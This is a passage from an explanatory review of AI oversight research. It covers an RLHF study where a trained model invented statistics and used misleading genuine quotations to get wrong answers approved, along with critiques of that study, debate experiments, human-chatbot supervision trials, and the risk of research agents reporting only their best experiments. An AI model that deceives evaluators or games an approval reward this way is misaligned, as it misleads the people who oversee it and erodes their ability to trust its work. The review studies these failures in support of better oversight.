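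| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward based on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward based on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved the trained models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but it was hardly more likely to be correct. They didn't seem to be trying less hard, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

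The arguments resembled bad citations. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained model's inventions were more convincing. In one case, it made up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and an evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing. The trained model also chose genuine fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. Software that verified quotations could have caught the invented ones, but not the genuine fragments used misleadingly.

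This result would strongly support the distinction between careless and selected errors, because the same people became worse at catching errors after the model was trained, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, found serious problems in the training setup. The code cut each passage to 482 tokens, so the model usually couldn't have found the answer. The reward models were given the question, the answers and the argument but none of the passage, so they could score only how convincing the argument sounded.

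Before reinforcement learning, the reading model already answered "B" 88.5% of the time. In the critics' reruns, the trained models chose the same letter for about 98% of questions. Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to the reward model and to a newer model that could handle longer texts. Accuracy now rose along with the reward.

The critique is also limited, because it repeated only one of the three training setups and did not repeat the experiment with human evaluators. The critics also changed the model and had it reason before answering. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept these changes, accuracy was much lower, though it did not fall during training as it had in the original setup. Missing text therefore can't explain the whole difference.

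Wen and colleagues reply that many developers shorten texts, and that real evaluators often lack time to read a long source. The second point is reasonable, since reviewers who judge a citation without opening the source are in the same position. The experiment is better evidence about that situation than about ordinary RLHF. It suggests that training against a judge who can't see the source may reward persuasive arguments instead of correct ones. The rerun suggests that giving the judge the source helps.

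### Giving a quotation an opponent

In AI debate, two debaters argue for opposite answers, so each has a reason to expose the other's misleading evidence. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) describe two early experiments that used questions about long stories. The judge had not read the story, but the debaters had and could quote from it. Software confirmed which quotations were genuine.

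Suppose a story contains the sentence "She swore she would never forgive him, then burst out laughing." One debater quotes "she would never forgive him". The software's existence check confirms that those words are in the story, but it can't detect that the quotation is unfair. The other debater can help the judge with the support check by quoting the end of the sentence, which shows what the first quotation left out.

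In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single expert argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Recchia and colleagues report that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy in both studies. Khan and colleagues also found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, so the judges' accuracy fell as the consultants improved. These results support the lesson that confirming a quotation isn't enough, but debate offers a partial remedy.

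Later results were less encouraging. In consultancy, the expert defends the wrong answer half the time, so trusting the expert is a poor strategy, but real models are usually right. Kenton and colleagues (2024) therefore let the model choose which answer to defend, and used weaker language models as judges. Debate had no consistent overall advantage over hearing from the model alone. Judges did better with debate when the model was wrong but worse when it was right. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published study in which any oversight method had helped human judges do better than hearing a modern model defend the answer it chose.

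### Supervisors who know the model's answer

Recchia and colleagues tested two simpler forms of help. In their first experiment, 192 people answered difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language, while questioning a chatbot. They knew the chatbot was usually but not always right. It had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Half the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers.

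The participants finished with 71% accuracy, compared with 75% for the chatbot alone. Reading both arguments made no significant difference overall. It improved accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

In the second experiment, GPT-4 answered 48 questions and was again right 75% of the time. A group of 106 freelancers saw its answer to each question and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. Freelancers with the list answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 74% for those without it. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions on the list were likely to help. Ten other people did the research without any AI assistance and also averaged 73%, with scores from 50% to 90%.

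Research made participants more confident even in wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that finding support for any part of an answer may have raised confidence in the whole. Someone who confirmed that a Lojban word means "cry", for example, might have trusted the rest of the translation more. Some trust was reasonable because the answers were usually right, and participants' confidence rose less when an answer was wrong. But they rarely did better than they would have by accepting every answer.

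This supports the concern that reviewers may read too much into a clean bibliography. It also shows that a supervisor can miss errors even when nobody selected them to be persuasive, since the researchers did not train GPT-4 to fool the participants. A supervisor could do worse with a model trained on human approval.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from participants giving their own answer when they knew it and trusting the model when they didn't. This strategy would stop helping once the model knew everything its supervisor knew.

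### What research agents let reviewers check

Research agents can design experiments, run them and write up the results, so the problem extends from single answers to whole studies. *Autonomous Research Agents* examined what the developers of 24 such systems had published. Of the 24, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Only 38% reported any method for checking that a result was new.

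Released code is useful, but a reviewer can open it and still not know whether it produced the reported result, just as a reviewer can find a cited paper and still not know whether it supports the claim. This supports the lesson from checking references, although the survey measured what developers disclosed, not how often their results were wrong. The survey's coders also agreed less with one another about novelty checks than about which files were available.

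Missing records matter more when an agent can try many experiments and report only the best. Suppose a treatment has no effect and each experiment has a 5% chance of suggesting that it does. If an agent runs 20 independent experiments, the chance that at least one looks successful is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The reported experiment could have genuine code and data and a correct calculation, so a reviewer would need a record of the other 19 to see the problem.

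Nine of the systems in the survey could use their results to decide what to do next without a human. Seven of them did this by mechanically rerunning the work. For another, the only evidence that its check was sound was the developers' own account. The one system whose check had been validated by outsiders predates language models and used physical measurements.

The survey also describes fields where passing a check is much stronger evidence. For example, a proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, so an agent trained to satisfy it can't succeed with a merely persuasive argument. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, but that is usually far less work than checking the proof.
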